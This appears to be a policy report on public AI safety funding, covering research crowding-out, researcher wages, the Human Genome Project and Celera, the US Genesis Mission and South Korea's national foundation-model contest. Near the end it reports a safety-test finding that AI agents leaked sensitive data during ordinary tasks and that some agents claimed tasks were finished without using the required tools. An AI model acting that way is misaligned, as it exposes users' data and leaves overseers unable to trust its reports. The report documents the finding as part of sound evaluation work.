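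There is less evidence on research that the state does itself, which is closer to what a public AI safety institute would do. *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that such research generally stimulates private research too, with some exceptions. Fornaro also describes public agricultural research centres in Brazil, which studied local soil and crops that nobody else had studied much, and did so without displacing work at other institutions.

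### When researchers are scarce

Even if companies respond to a subsidy by spending more, they may not do much more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries. Training a physicist takes years, so a sudden increase in government funding for physics mostly raises the pay of existing physicists.

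A study of American survey data on pay found that federal research spending raised the wages of scientists and engineers, particularly in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same increase. Companies without federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research.

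The effect on AI safety could be large because the field is small. Suppose a country's 1,000 AI safety researchers all work for companies, which spend $500 million a year on their pay. The state then spends $100 million a year hiring safety researchers, and the companies still spend $500 million. If 30 per cent of the new money goes to higher pay, the country gets $70 million of extra research, valued at the old wages. If 50 per cent does, it gets $50 million.

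| Public money absorbed by higher pay | Average pay | All researchers | Employed by the state | Employed by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 30% | $526,000 | 1,140 | 190 | 950 |
| 50% | $545,000 | 1,100 | 183 | 917 |
| All | $600,000 | 1,000 | 167 | 833 |

In the middle two rows, the country gains 100 to 140 safety researchers while the companies lose 50 to 83. The companies would still be spending $500 million, so their accounts would show no change. If they spent more on pay to keep all their staff, an economist would record crowding in, even though the companies had no more researchers than before.

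These shares are a little more pessimistic than Goolsbee's. He estimated that the usual figures for what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If a figure of 100 is 50 per cent too high, the true figure is 67, so higher pay would have absorbed a third of the money. If it is 30 per cent too high, higher pay would have absorbed 23 per cent.

Later studies also find an effect on pay, though its size varies. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, found that subsidies in OECD countries raised business research spending by roughly 20 per cent more than research employment, which suggests higher wages. In the simpler comparisons by Moretti and colleagues, research employment rose much more than pay. The results may differ because an industry can recruit from other industries as well as from abroad, while a whole country has fewer sources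 of recruits.

AI safety can recruit from the much larger number of people who work on making models more capable, so it may be able to grow faster than physics could. Recruiting them would also slow capability research slightly. But they are already very well paid, so a public body would have to come close to matching their pay or offer them something else. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argues for funding the training of scientists, since paying for more research achieves little if the number of scientists does not grow. Funding training would suit a programme that has several years, but not one that expects dangerous systems within two.

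Frontier AI companies also spend heavily on computing power, which Goolsbee's wage estimates do not cover. The same logic could still apply to chips, because a state that bought a large share of a limited supply would raise the price for everyone else, including companies that wanted chips for safety research.

### What applies to safety spending

Companies have to do some safety work to sell their products. A bank will not buy an AI model that reveals its customers' details, so the developer has to fix this whether or not the state helps. Public money for such work would probably replace the company's own. Wallsten, in *The R&D Boondoggle*, argues that officials should fund research that benefits society and that companies would not do anyway, but acknowledges that it would be difficult to reward officials for choosing well. Companies also relabel spending to qualify for public money. Fornaro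 cites evidence that Chinese companies did so in response to tax breaks for research.

Other safety work is a shared good. If one company finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, every developer can use it, and the company that paid for it gains little over its rivals. Companies therefore tend to spend too little on this research, so public money has less private spending to replace. SEMATECH is also most useful as a model for this kind of work. Its members were fierce competitors, but they paid for a common laboratory under rules that set a minimum contribution for each, which made it harder to rely on others to fund it.

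The 5 to 6 per cent figure does not apply to AI safety spending. Companies in the OECD data added their own money because public research had made other projects more profitable, whereas a safety test that finds a fault mainly creates more work. The company may pay for the repair if its customers or a regulator insist, but then the customers or regulator deserve much of the credit. Public funding can also help companies that struggle to borrow, but a company as rich as Anthropic does not need that help. Any private money that a programme did bring in could go entirely into making models more capable.

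Cutting duplication is also less clearly beneficial in AI safety than in chipmaking. If two companies test for the same danger in different ways, one may catch what the other misses. A shared laboratory that replaced both tests would save money, but a mistake in its method could affect every model it examined. Companies could avoid this by sharing expensive equipment and results while keeping separate teams to check the most serious dangers.

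Critics of defence research have long argued that secrecy keeps its benefits from civilian companies, and SEMATECH had a milder version of this problem. At first, equipment makers that developed a product with its help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Non-members and the equipment makers objected, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. A year's head start could help a chipmaker compete, but if a national AI programme held back a safety method for a year, other companies' models would be more dangerous than necessary during that time, and members would be exposed to the danger too.

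## The Human Genome Project and its private rival

Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. Its scientists agreed to publish their results within a day of producing them. In 1998 a new company, soon named Celera, announced that it would do the same job faster and sell access to the results. State programmes and companies seldom pursue the same goal so openly, and an economist has since measured part of the harm caused by Celera's restrictions on its data.

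### The public plan

The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) formally launched the project in 1990, with a budget of $3 billion over 15 years. The US House Committee on Science's *The Human Genome Project* (1998), the record of a hearing held a month after the company's announcement, puts spending by then at about $1.9 billion. Only a small part of that had gone on sequencing human DNA, or reading its bases in order, and the rest had paid for maps of the genome, better technology and work on simpler organisms. Researchers had published about 10 per cent of the human sequence, roughly half of it in finished form. They planned to complete it by 2005 with at most one error in 10,000 bases.

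The closest thing the project had to safety spending was the part of the two agencies' budgets set aside for ethical, legal and social questions, such as whether insurers or employers could use genetic information against people.

### Release within a day

In the early 1990s the American agencies gave researchers six months to release their data. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had shared data daily while sequencing a worm, proposed the same practice for human DNA at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the daily-release rule to laboratories' practical need to check one another's work and avoid sequencing the same stretch twice. Many supporters also wanted to stop anyone from patenting raw sequence. In April 1997 the NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, told its large sequencing laboratories to release any assembled stretch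 of 2,000 bases or more within 24 hours.

Maynard Olson, a geneticist at the University of Washington, objected that a laboratory needed more than a day to check whether its machines were working properly. Craig Venter, who ran a non-profit genome institute and would later lead Celera, opposed imposing the rule on every laboratory. In 1997, some laboratories were still releasing data only every three months.

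The funders could enforce the rule because scientists badly wanted to take part. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. When Germany planned to give its drug companies three months of privileged access, American officials warned that Germany would in effect be leaving the project. By 1998 the German government had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the plan.

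A government would have less influence over AI companies, because the richest do not need research grants. It might have to require them by law to share safety findings this quickly.

### Celera's challenge

In May 1998 Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, said they would substantially complete the human sequence in three years at a tenth of the public project's cost. The Scientist's *Privatizing the Human Genome?* put the cost of their plan at $150 million to $300 million. Comparing this with the public project's $3 billion overstated the saving, because the public budget also covered maps, technology and work on other organisms. Venter told Congress that his plan would have been impossible without the earlier public work. The Department of Energy had paid for data that he intended to use to link his pieces of sequence.

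Sequencing machines can read only short fragments of DNA. The public laboratories first mapped where each large piece of DNA belonged in the genome, then broke the piece up, sequenced the fragments and reassembled them. Venter proposed to break up the whole genome at once, without mapping it first, and have computers reassemble it from overlapping fragments. His method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, saved the time spent on mapping but made gaps and wrongly joined sequences more likely.

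Venter says an NIH review panel rejected his proposal to try the method on a bacterium because the panel thought the method could not work. He published the bacterium's complete sequence in 1995. The Department of Energy, which reviewed proposals differently, paid him to sequence other microbes. This gives some support to Forethought's concern that a single AI project would try fewer ideas, and suggests that even two public funders are better than one.

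Celera planned to release data every three months, charge for access to its database and seek patents on 100 to 300 promising targets for drugs and tests. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes Venter's reply to critics of the delay: "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never".

### What each side changed

Collins told Congress that this was not a race. The project's advisers had just recommended keeping to the plan for a complete, high-quality sequence by 2005, or sooner if possible. But according to *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010), the project's leaders soon moved the finish to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft before then. They also asked for more money, and the Wellcome Trust had doubled its commitment in the same month as the company's announcement. The private rival seems to have increased public spending, though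 some politicians had wondered whether it made that spending unnecessary.

Many observers credited Celera with the faster timetable. Some of the speedup might have happened anyway, because the project had already met its earlier goals ahead of schedule and sequencing was getting cheaper.

Celera assembled its sequence by combining its own fragments with the public project's data, as *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* describes, while customers had to pay for access to its database. The public laboratories were supplying their competitor every day, but every gene they published was one Celera could no longer charge for. Rapid sharing therefore became a way to compete as well as a scientific principle. In 1998 the Department of Energy considered working with Celera, but dropped the idea after the Wellcome Trust found out.

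On 26 June 2000, President Clinton announced the first survey of the entire human genome at the White House, with Venter and Collins beside him. According to Emmett's *The Human Genome*, the survey consisted of two products, a public "working draft" and Celera's "first assembly". Tech Brew's *The Human Genome Project's legacy is still yielding new advances* (2025) describes the date as part of a negotiated tie. About a month earlier, the public side still had what the scientist David Haussler called a "pile of DNA" fragments.

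Both sides published their drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing the human genome, but the public laboratories continued until April 2003. The project's leaders then declared it complete, although about 8 per cent of the genome was still missing.

### Whether speed cost quality

Olson predicted in 1998 that Celera's sequence would have more than 100,000 serious gaps, where nobody could be sure how the neighbouring pieces fitted together. He thought researchers would spend decades repairing it one small region at a time. Venter answered, "Quick does not mean dirty". He planned to read the genome ten times, cover more than 99.9 per cent of it and match the public project's accuracy.

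David Galas, who had run the Department of Energy's part of the project, proposed a compromise. The public laboratories could publish a draft covering about 95 per cent of the genome within three years and finish it later, when the work would be easier and cheaper. Medical researchers would get most of the benefit sooner.

Celera's draft was a poor test of Olson's prediction, because the company had used public data to assemble it. By then, scientists had finished the genome of the fruit fly, which Venter had chosen as a trial of his method. But Strivens (2000) reports in *Life Will Never Be the Same* that they still disagreed about whether the method would work for genomes as large as the human one.

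The public project temporarily gave up quality for speed in 2000. It could repair its draft genome because its funders kept paying after the draft was announced at the White House. Celera had less reason to continue, since its customers were paying for early access to data that would soon be free. A public AI programme could similarly pay for safety work that companies lose interest in once a product is on sale, such as studying rare failures in older models.

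Aristides Patrinos, who oversaw the Department of Energy's share of the project, told Congress that faster sequencing would also force people to deal with ethical issues such as privacy and discrimination sooner. Similarly, if a national AI programme brought dangerous capabilities forward by two years, safety researchers would have two years less to prepare and would need to work faster to make up for it.

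### What Celera's restrictions cost

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera controlled the use of genes it had sequenced but the public project had not. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the public project would soon release the same sequences.

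In a 2013 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Williams compared 1,682 of these genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

Part of this difference could exist because the public project deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, which may have left Celera with less interesting ones. To account for this, Williams adjusted for how many papers scientists had written about each gene before 2001. She also compared research on each gene before and after the public project released it, and found that research increased in the first year after release.

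Her third test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year of its release. Scientists knew less about the second group for years afterwards. The results are consistent with one extra year of restrictions causing a permanent loss of one year of research. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

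The timing of licence negotiations may explain why companies held back. Suppose a company could spend $10 million developing a test that would earn $12 million. Before starting, it would refuse to pay more than $2 million for a licence. Once it has spent the $10 million, it would rather pay $11 million for the licence than abandon the test, even though it would lose $9 million overall. A company that expects this may never start. Williams found that Celera usually negotiated licences after the discovery, when its customers were in this weaker position.

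Williams does not conclude that Celera did more harm than good. Celera's restrictions lasted about one year for 1,047 genes and two years for 635, a combined delay of roughly 2,300 years. If Celera's arrival led the public project to release the other 26,200 genes just five weeks earlier on average, that would save about 2,500 years. This comparison is crude because it treats all genes as equally important, but it shows how a modest acceleration could outweigh the restrictions.

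Williams suggests that, once Celera had entered the race, paying it a lump sum might have been better than letting it restrict use of the genes it had sequenced. The government could have bought the company's rights and published all the data straight away. It could also buy and publish an AI company's method for detecting deception in models, which would reward the company and let its competitors use the method immediately.

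### The genome project as a model for AI

In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, Coral (2024) argues that governments should learn from the project how to direct a revolutionary technology towards public benefit. She thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons have been counterproductive. The genome project does offer a more encouraging precedent than the Manhattan Project for sharing knowledge across borders, and its public research attracted private investment.

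The main problem with comparing the genome race to AI development is that an incomplete genome harmed nobody. Scientists could publish a flawed draft, use the good parts and correct the rest later. A company that releases a dangerous AI system early may be unable to fix it before someone uses it to cause harm. In the race models, a close rival leads developers to cut the precautions that prevent a disaster, whereas the public genome project mainly put off finishing the sequence, which it could still do.

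Rapid release would also need limits. Publishing a test that finds faults in many models could help every developer, but publishing model weights or instructions for getting round a safeguard could help attackers just as quickly. An AI version of the Bermuda rule would need someone to separate safe findings from dangerous ones, a step the original did not require and one that would probably take more than a day.

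The balance of money is also different. The public genome project had about ten times Celera's planned budget and an eight-year start. In AI, the companies have the head start and already spend billions of dollars on compute, so a new state laboratory would be closer to Celera's position. Celera still seems to have changed the timetable of its much larger competitor, so even a small state project could make AI companies hurry if they thought it might overtake them.

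A state laboratory might also depend on its competitors for equipment. Olson warned in 1998 that toolmakers could stop selling their best instruments and use them to compete with scientists. He imagined microscope companies that sold only images. AI companies already use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so a public safety institute that relied on those companies for its research tools could be left with older models.

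## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the American government's programme for using AI in science, leaves the building of general-purpose models to private companies. On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed the order creating it, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Department of Energy leads the work through its 17 national laboratories, and Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs it. The programme aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years.

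The Genesis Mission uses AI as a tool for research on nuclear energy, critical minerals, biotechnology, computer chips and quantum computing. People have compared it with the Manhattan Project, but it is not the race to AGI that the US-China commission had proposed a year earlier.

### The platform and its models

The US Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers, experimental facilities and data to form the American Science and Security Platform. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the result as a single AI-driven system for discovery. In the most ambitious version, AI agents would propose an experiment, run it in a robotic laboratory and use the results to choose the next one.

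The government is paying for some models of its own. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at national laboratories. Zhang (2025), who covers science policy for the American Institute of Physics, reports that $30 million of this went to Argonne National Laboratory for self-improving models in several sciences, and $40 million to four laboratories for a shared cloud service. The department's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), which it keeps up to date, also lists an open models initiative launched in August 2026.

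Argonne's $30 million is far too little to compete with a frontier company. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every ten hours in the first nine months of 2026. For more general work, research teams that win Genesis awards can use advanced models supplied by companies.

The programme therefore adds no new competitor near the frontier and gives companies little extra reason to hurry. It could still speed them up indirectly, because some of its projects use AI to design chips, and better chips would eventually make computing power cheaper for every developer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper computing power can make AI either safer or more dangerous.

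### Where the public money goes

In March 2026 the department invited research teams to compete for $293 million. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the programme, describes two kinds of project. Phase I projects last six to nine months and get less than $1 million each, which he thinks is only enough to show that an idea might work. Phase II projects get more money over several years.

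Large teams in this competition had to include a company, and the department encouraged small teams to include one (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Lockwood adds that company partners had to sign legally binding letters of commitment, whereas earlier competitions had asked only for letters of support.

The first results came in July. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects:

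| Type of institution | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |

Companies made up 46 per cent of the institutions but led only 7 per cent of the projects. The department did not say how much of the money would go to them. Many of the companies are probably not AI developers, since the projects cover subjects such as mining and fusion. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads one of the 12 Phase II projects that the department announced in October, which share $159 million.

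The programme has also spread beyond the Department of Energy. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Future funding is less certain. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate committee's draft in November instead allowed about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Temporary funding at the 2026 level runs out on 11 December.

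### What companies give

Private support comes mostly through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026. By July it included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. Gil put the number of participating organisations at about 70 in November.

In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026). The other six, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the memory maker Micron, pledged the remaining sum of about $400 million.

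These pledges probably overlap with earlier ones. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million of partner support in credits, model access, expertise and some direct funding. Adding that to the later pledges would give at least $3.2 billion, but the total for industry was $2.5 billion by late November. Google's $150 million may include the $40 million of AI tokens and cloud credits that Google Cloud (2026) announced at the July summit.

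Even $2.5 billion is about four times the $613 million in the department's first two funding rounds. Most studies of crowding in and crowding out examine public money going to companies, so they are of limited use for a programme in which companies also give so much to the state.

### What a credit costs

A computing credit lets a researcher use a company's computers or models without paying the usual price. The company counts the pledge at that price, but its actual cost depends on how busy its computers are and whether anyone uses the credits.

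Suppose a company pledges $100 million in credits and researchers use $70 million of them. If the company has idle computers and spends 40 cents on electricity and other running costs for each dollar of service, the pledge costs it $28 million. If its computers are full, it has to turn away $70 million of paying work. If it has idle computers but the researchers would have bought $20 million of the service anyway, it loses that revenue and spends $20 million running the other $50 million of work, for a total cost of $40 million.

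The expensive case may be common in 2026 because computing power is scarce. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) pointed out in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve the promised capacity for researchers. Without reserved capacity, scientists could hold credits for computers that paying customers were already using.

The pledges are still small for the richest companies. Anthropic's $150 million pledge is less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the credits took computing power in proportion from all the company's work, and safety research gets the 5 per cent share that Gan assumes, safety research would lose $7.5 million of computing power at customer prices. Managers could also protect safety research completely by taking the capacity from other work.

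### What a company gets for it

Lockwood finds it unclear what companies gain from joining the research projects. The benefit to companies that offer credits is clearer. AWS's *Government Accelerator Initiatives* sets out the terms for up to $50 million of Genesis credits between 2026 and 2028. To receive them, a federal agency must already have a contract that lets it use AWS and must first certify that it has moved or modernised some of its computing. The credits therefore work partly as a discount that encourages existing customers to move more work to AWS. When the credits run out, it may be cheaper for the agency to keep paying AWS than to move everything again.

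Google has similar commercial hopes. Its public-sector business has promoted a government version of its Gemini models as an AI backbone for the Department of Energy. The programme is also a customer of Nvidia and AMD. Lockwood lists three supercomputers that carry the Genesis name. Two use Nvidia chips, and the third, with about 10,000 processors, uses AMD's. Scientists who write their software for one company's chips have a reason to ask for the same chips next time.

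Companies may also want the goodwill of a government that can suspend their products, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. None of these benefits requires a company to make its models safer.

### Safety and security conditions

Under the executive order, the department must apply uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity to outside partners, including companies, that use the programme's data and models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. In early 2026, FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* listed a cybersecurity strategy among the department's coming deadlines. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, from the law firm Carlton Fields, warns businesses to expect expensive data and cybersecurity obligations and negotiations over who is liable for harm caused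 by AI.

These rules mainly protect the government's information. They could also make a company's own models harder to steal, but only if the company improved security throughout its business. A company that spent $20 million on a separate, well-guarded system for federal data would increase its security spending without making its model weights any safer.

The department's July announcements of awards and partner commitments include no conditions on how a company tests its models for danger, when it pauses development or how it protects its model weights. Several of the donors had signed safety commitments with the White House by October, but under a separate accord.

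The government is in a weak position to demand more in return for the credits, because it receives them. It has more influence over the research awards. Since large teams need a company partner, the department could accept only companies that publish a safety framework or allow outside testing. This would put little pressure on a frontier company that wanted no award, but it might matter to smaller developers.

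The programme also creates dangers. A system that designs useful enzymes and tests them in an automated laboratory might help someone design harmful ones. The Institute for Law & AI sees the order as an opportunity to modernise oversight of such "dual-use" research, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Modernising it would require further action by Congress and federal agencies, because the order cannot create new legal authority.

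### How much of the research concerns AI safety

AI safety seems to make up little of the programme's research. In July the department highlighted nuclear energy, critical minerals, chip design and commercial fusion. The largest project, at $60 million over three years, aims to make nuclear facilities safer, faster to build and cheaper to run. Its safety work concerns nuclear facilities, so its funding should not be counted as AI safety spending.

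The October awards follow the same pattern. At least nine of the 12 Phase II projects have no stated AI safety purpose. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" as the administration's new name for AI, describes these nine as projects on fusion, the structure of RNA, particle physics, geothermal energy, rare-earth elements, enzymes, rugged microchips, particle accelerators and quantum computing.

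Those nine are 3 per cent of the 297 projects in the programme's first year, so some of the smaller projects could study AI safety. The department has sorted its July awards by type of institution, which doesn't show what share study safety. Some of the scientific work may also have safety benefits. A team that lets AI run a particle accelerator has to find out when the AI makes mistakes, and its methods might be useful elsewhere. But those methods would not necessarily catch a model that was deliberately deceiving its testers.

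On this evidence, the programme is unlikely to crowd out much private safety research, because it funds little that companies could use as a substitute. It also seems equally unlikely to lead companies to do more safety research.

### Information and staff

Information moves most visibly from companies to laboratories. Google DeepMind has given all 17 national laboratories early access to some of its science tools, and AWS offers agencies training and advice from its specialists. Laboratory staff can learn from this what the models do well and where they fail, but they would learn much more from seeing how the developers trained and tested them.

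Companies could learn from the laboratories in return. If a chemist finds that a model repeatedly suggests an unstable compound, the developer could use the example to improve the model. A laboratory with nuclear expertise might also notice that a model gives away dangerous information. The order calls for standard agreements on cooperative research, data use and model sharing, and for policies on trade secrets and the ownership of inventions. These could make exchanges easier, but the purposes Morrison Foerster lists do not include reporting a model's dangers.

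The programme is setting up training for scientists who will know both federal laboratories and industry. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026) invites universities to design four-year doctoral programmes in AI and another science. Students must complete one research placement at a national laboratory or similar federal facility and another in industry. This fits Romer's argument for increasing the supply of scientists, but a student who starts in autumn 2027 will not finish until 2031. The fellowship must also support the Genesis Mission's scientific challenges, so it will not necessarily produce AI safety researchers.

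The order also provides for placing interns, apprentices and fellows in national laboratories. The July announcements give the number of institutions but not of people, so they do not show how many staff have moved between companies and laboratories, or whether any came from safety teams. The programme has so few safety projects that it probably does little to raise safety researchers' pay.

### Whether the money came from other research

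An executive order cannot provide new funding, so the department had to start with money it already had or expected to get. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank Institute for Progress, traces the sources of the first two rounds of funding. Most of the money came from the department's regular annual budget, including money for projects that its Office of Science already funded, or from the laboratories' own research funds. Some came from the large budget law that Congress passed in 2025.

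Lockwood thinks the department took the $293 million from the research budgets of its existing offices, relabelled it as Genesis money and made researchers in those offices compete to get it back. He also notes that the earlier $320 million included existing programmes, such as $79 million for a long-running scientific computing scheme and $16 million for a fusion facility.

The most specific estimate of the loss is weak. Granted AI's *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, a blog post by a company that serves grant applicants, says the department was moving nearly 10 per cent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget into Genesis grants. That would be about $840 million. The $293 million round equals 3.5 per cent of the budget, and together with the December round it would equal only 7.3 per cent, even if all the money came from that office.

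*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in November Gil disputed accounts of his office diverting research funds to the programme. In his interview with Wilkinson that month, he stressed the need for more investment from Congress and said, "We are limited by funding".

The evidence for relabelling is fairly good, but it does not show how much any field lost. If the department takes $10 million from fusion research and awards it to fusion teams that use AI, fusion as a whole loses nothing, but a team that does not need AI may lose its grant. Settling the dispute would require comparing grants in each field before and after the programme began, and separating the programme's effects from those of other budget cuts.

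Scientists have worried about the Office of Science since soon after the department reorganised in late 2025, when observers told Cho, a science journalist, that the office might shrink and be left with whatever research did not fit elsewhere. The White House's 2027 budget request gave them more reason to worry. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the request proposed closing an atmospheric research facility and cutting fusion research by 6 per cent and computing research by 1 per cent, while funding new offices for fusion and for AI and quantum technology. Part of the fusion cut may therefore be a transfer to the new fusion office.

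The same request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, welcomes the Genesis awards in Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, but worries about this much larger cut because the foundation has supported research behind modern AI for decades. If Congress approved the cut, universities might train fewer of the researchers AI companies later hire, including for safety work. That could easily matter more to the companies' safety teams than anything the Genesis Mission has paid for so far.

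## South Korea's contest for a national foundation model

Unlike the Genesis Mission, South Korea's programme supports companies in building general-purpose models. The science ministry launched it in June 2025 as a contest for a national foundation model. The ministry gives the competing teams chips, data and help with hiring, and eliminates some teams at scheduled reviews. The original target was for the models to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

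Because the ministry has explained how it awards points, outsiders can compare what it rewarded with what the companies did.

### The teams and the reviews

Five teams entered the contest, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. At the first review, on 15 January 2026, the ministry ranked LG first and dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (asiae.co.kr, 2026) reports that observers had expected the ministry to drop only one team.

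Naver Cloud failed on originality. The ministry wanted models that Korean companies had developed independently. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026) says the ministry objected to the weights in Naver's encoder, a component that turns inputs such as images into numbers the rest of the model can use.

The ministry then opened a place to new applicants and the teams it had just dropped. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, another large internet company, said they were not considering it. Many people in the industry thought a second attempt carried too much risk for too little benefit, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, took the place.

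Motif was eliminated in the second review, on 18 August. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and each received more computing power for the next stage. An official says in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, that renting the chips for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027.

### How much safety counted

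At the second review, the ministry divided 100 points as follows, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*:

| Part of the review | Points available | Teams' average |
|---|---|---|
| International index of AI performance | 25 | 9.48 |
| Korean test of seven subjects, including safety | 15 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups, as professional users | 15 | 10.53 |
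| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 |

Usefulness counted for 40 points, made up of all 25 from users and 15 of the 35 from experts. Unlike usefulness, originality also had a minimum standard, and the experts checked whether each model met it.

Safety was one of seven subjects in a test worth 15 points out of 100. The others were mathematics, general knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The published breakdown does not give a separate weight for safety, but if the seven subjects counted equally, it was worth about 2 points.

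Even those points did little to separate the teams. The best score on the Korean test was 13.4 and the average was 13.05, so the worst team was at most 1.4 points behind the best across all seven subjects. The international index did not add a safety test. 서 (2026) lists its nine components in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, and they cover skills such as coding, physics and banking tasks. The component closest to safety measures factual accuracy and made-up answers.

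The scoring gave teams little reason to spend scarce time on safety before a review. With equal weights, a team that raised its safety mark from 80 to 100 per cent would have gained about 0.4 points, compared with 5 points for the same improvement in its user ratings. Five more points would have kept Motif in the contest, since its total was about 4 points below the average of the other three teams.

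The teams still had customers and reputations to protect, so a low safety score does not mean they ignored safety. But the ministry had shown in January that it would exclude a strong company for missing a minimum standard. It could have set a minimum standard for safety too, for example by excluding any model that gave usable help with a serious cyberattack.

### The safety institute's part

South Korea has had a public AI safety institute since November 2024. 이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 but published little more than their names and the areas it had tested. The list of tested models may include early versions of the contest's models, but it probably misses those the ministry judged in the second review in August 2026, because it ends four months earlier. The review's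 published scoring gave the institute no role.

The science ministry runs the contest and also oversees the research body that the institute belongs to. This creates a conflict of interest, because poor results for the contest's models would embarrass the ministry as well as the companies. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. 이 reports that some in the industry think the institute kept results private partly because they would have exposed the gap between Korean models and those of the largest foreign companies.

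In June 2026 the institute's director promised to publish as much as possible in future, unless the company concerned refused. Companies with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. The ministry could remove that choice by making publication a condition of receiving its chips.

The institute has relevant tests to offer. By October it was testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, according to *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026). In its first detailed report, written with Singapore's institute, it had already found that AI agents could leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Some agents also reported tasks as finished when they had not used the tools the tasks required.

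### What the companies did

In the weeks before the second review, the teams concentrated on showing that their models were useful. SK Telecom strengthened its consortium, LG presented research at a major conference and Upstage released demonstrations of its services (서, 2026, *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력*). These activities match the ministry's emphasis on practical use, although companies also have commercial reasons for them.

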